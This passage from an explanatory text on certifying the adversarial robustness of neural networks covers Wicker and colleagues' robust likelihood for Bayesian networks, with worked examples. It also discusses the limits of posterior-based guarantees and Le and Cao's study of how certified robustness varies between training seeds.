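Certification often fails because training gives a network no reason to have tight output limits. Wicker, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness*, therefore change the likelihood. For a training image $x$ with label $y$, they use

$$\lambda\, p(y \mid x, w) + (1 - \lambda) \min_{x'} p(y \mid x', w),$$

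where the minimum is over all inputs within the chosen radius. They replace this minimum by a lower bound from interval bound propagation, which works with any of the usual sampling or optimisation methods.

With their choice of $\lambda = 0.25$, a weight setting that gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 on the original image but 0.20 in the worst case has a likelihood of 0.39. A setting that gives probabilities of 0.90 and 0.80 has a likelihood of 0.83. The posterior therefore puts more probability on weights that remain accurate when the input changes.

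The values of this function for the different labels needn't sum to 1, because each label has its own worst input, although the paper describes the function as a well-defined probability. If the probability of one of two classes is 0.6 at $x$ and ranges from 0.4 to 0.7 nearby, the two likelihoods are 0.45 and 0.325, which sum to 0.775. The function still works as a training objective, but the spread of outputs across weight samples loses its usual meaning, as it does with adversarial training.

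On MNIST at a radius of 0.1, networks with standard training had a certified accuracy of zero, even when they resisted PGD. Networks trained on PGD attacks were about 80% accurate under PGD, but their certified accuracy was also zero. The new likelihood raised certified accuracy to as much as 75%, and to about 50% on CIFAR-10 at the much smaller radius of 1/255. These certificates apply to the average over a fixed set of weight samples and don't depend on boxes of weights. A network that draws new samples for each prediction therefore also needs a statistical bound.

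This kind of training can also reduce accuracy. In the 2023 experiment with traffic signs, a network with ordinary training was 98% accurate but had no certified images, while the one with robust training was 72% accurate.

### What every guarantee assumes

Every guarantee applies to a given posterior, which is usually an approximation. For example, the two thermometers from an earlier section have weights with equal means, standard deviations of 1 and a correlation of −0.9. If both readings start at 1, and one rises by up to 0.5 while the other falls by the same amount, a sampled network's output can change by more than 1 when its two weights differ by more than 2. The probability of this is 0.30 under the exact posterior but 0.001 under the mean-field approximation. Even a perfect verification of the mean-field network would give 0.001, and the calculation would not show that this is wrong.

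Every guarantee also applies only to a given region of inputs. A guarantee that limits the change to each pixel covers sensor noise within that limit, but usually not a small rotation, which can change many pixels by far more. A certificate for one photograph doesn't cover another, so certifying a whole test set doesn't guarantee robustness on new images.

### Differences between training seeds

Robustness can vary greatly even between networks that differ only in their random training seed. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (January 2026), Le and Cao trained ten ordinary image classifiers on MNIST, stopping each at 99.4% accuracy. They tried to certify each network's robustness on the same 100 test images with α,β-CROWN, a leading verification program, allowing five minutes per image.

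At a radius of 0.007, the networks' certified robustness averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points, while the standard deviation of their accuracy was only 0.057 points. When the networks classified photographs of the surface of Mars as showing frost or not, the standard deviation of certified robustness reached 11.8 points. The largest improvement in the eleven papers on certified robustness that Le and Cao surveyed was smaller, at 9.85 points, and none of those papers reported confidence intervals.

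Choosing the most robust network doesn't always solve the problem. When Le and Cao split the 100 test images in half, the networks' scores on the two halves correlated at above 0.96 for MNIST, but at as low as 0.31 for the Mars photographs.

The ten classifiers weren't Bayesian networks, but they could serve as the members of a deep ensemble. Each is 99.4% accurate, so they must choose the same class for nearly all ordinary test images, even though their certified robustness differs greatly. The seed can also affect comparisons between Bayesian methods. If researchers train only one network with HMC and one with dropout, they can't tell whether a difference in robustness comes from the method or the seed.
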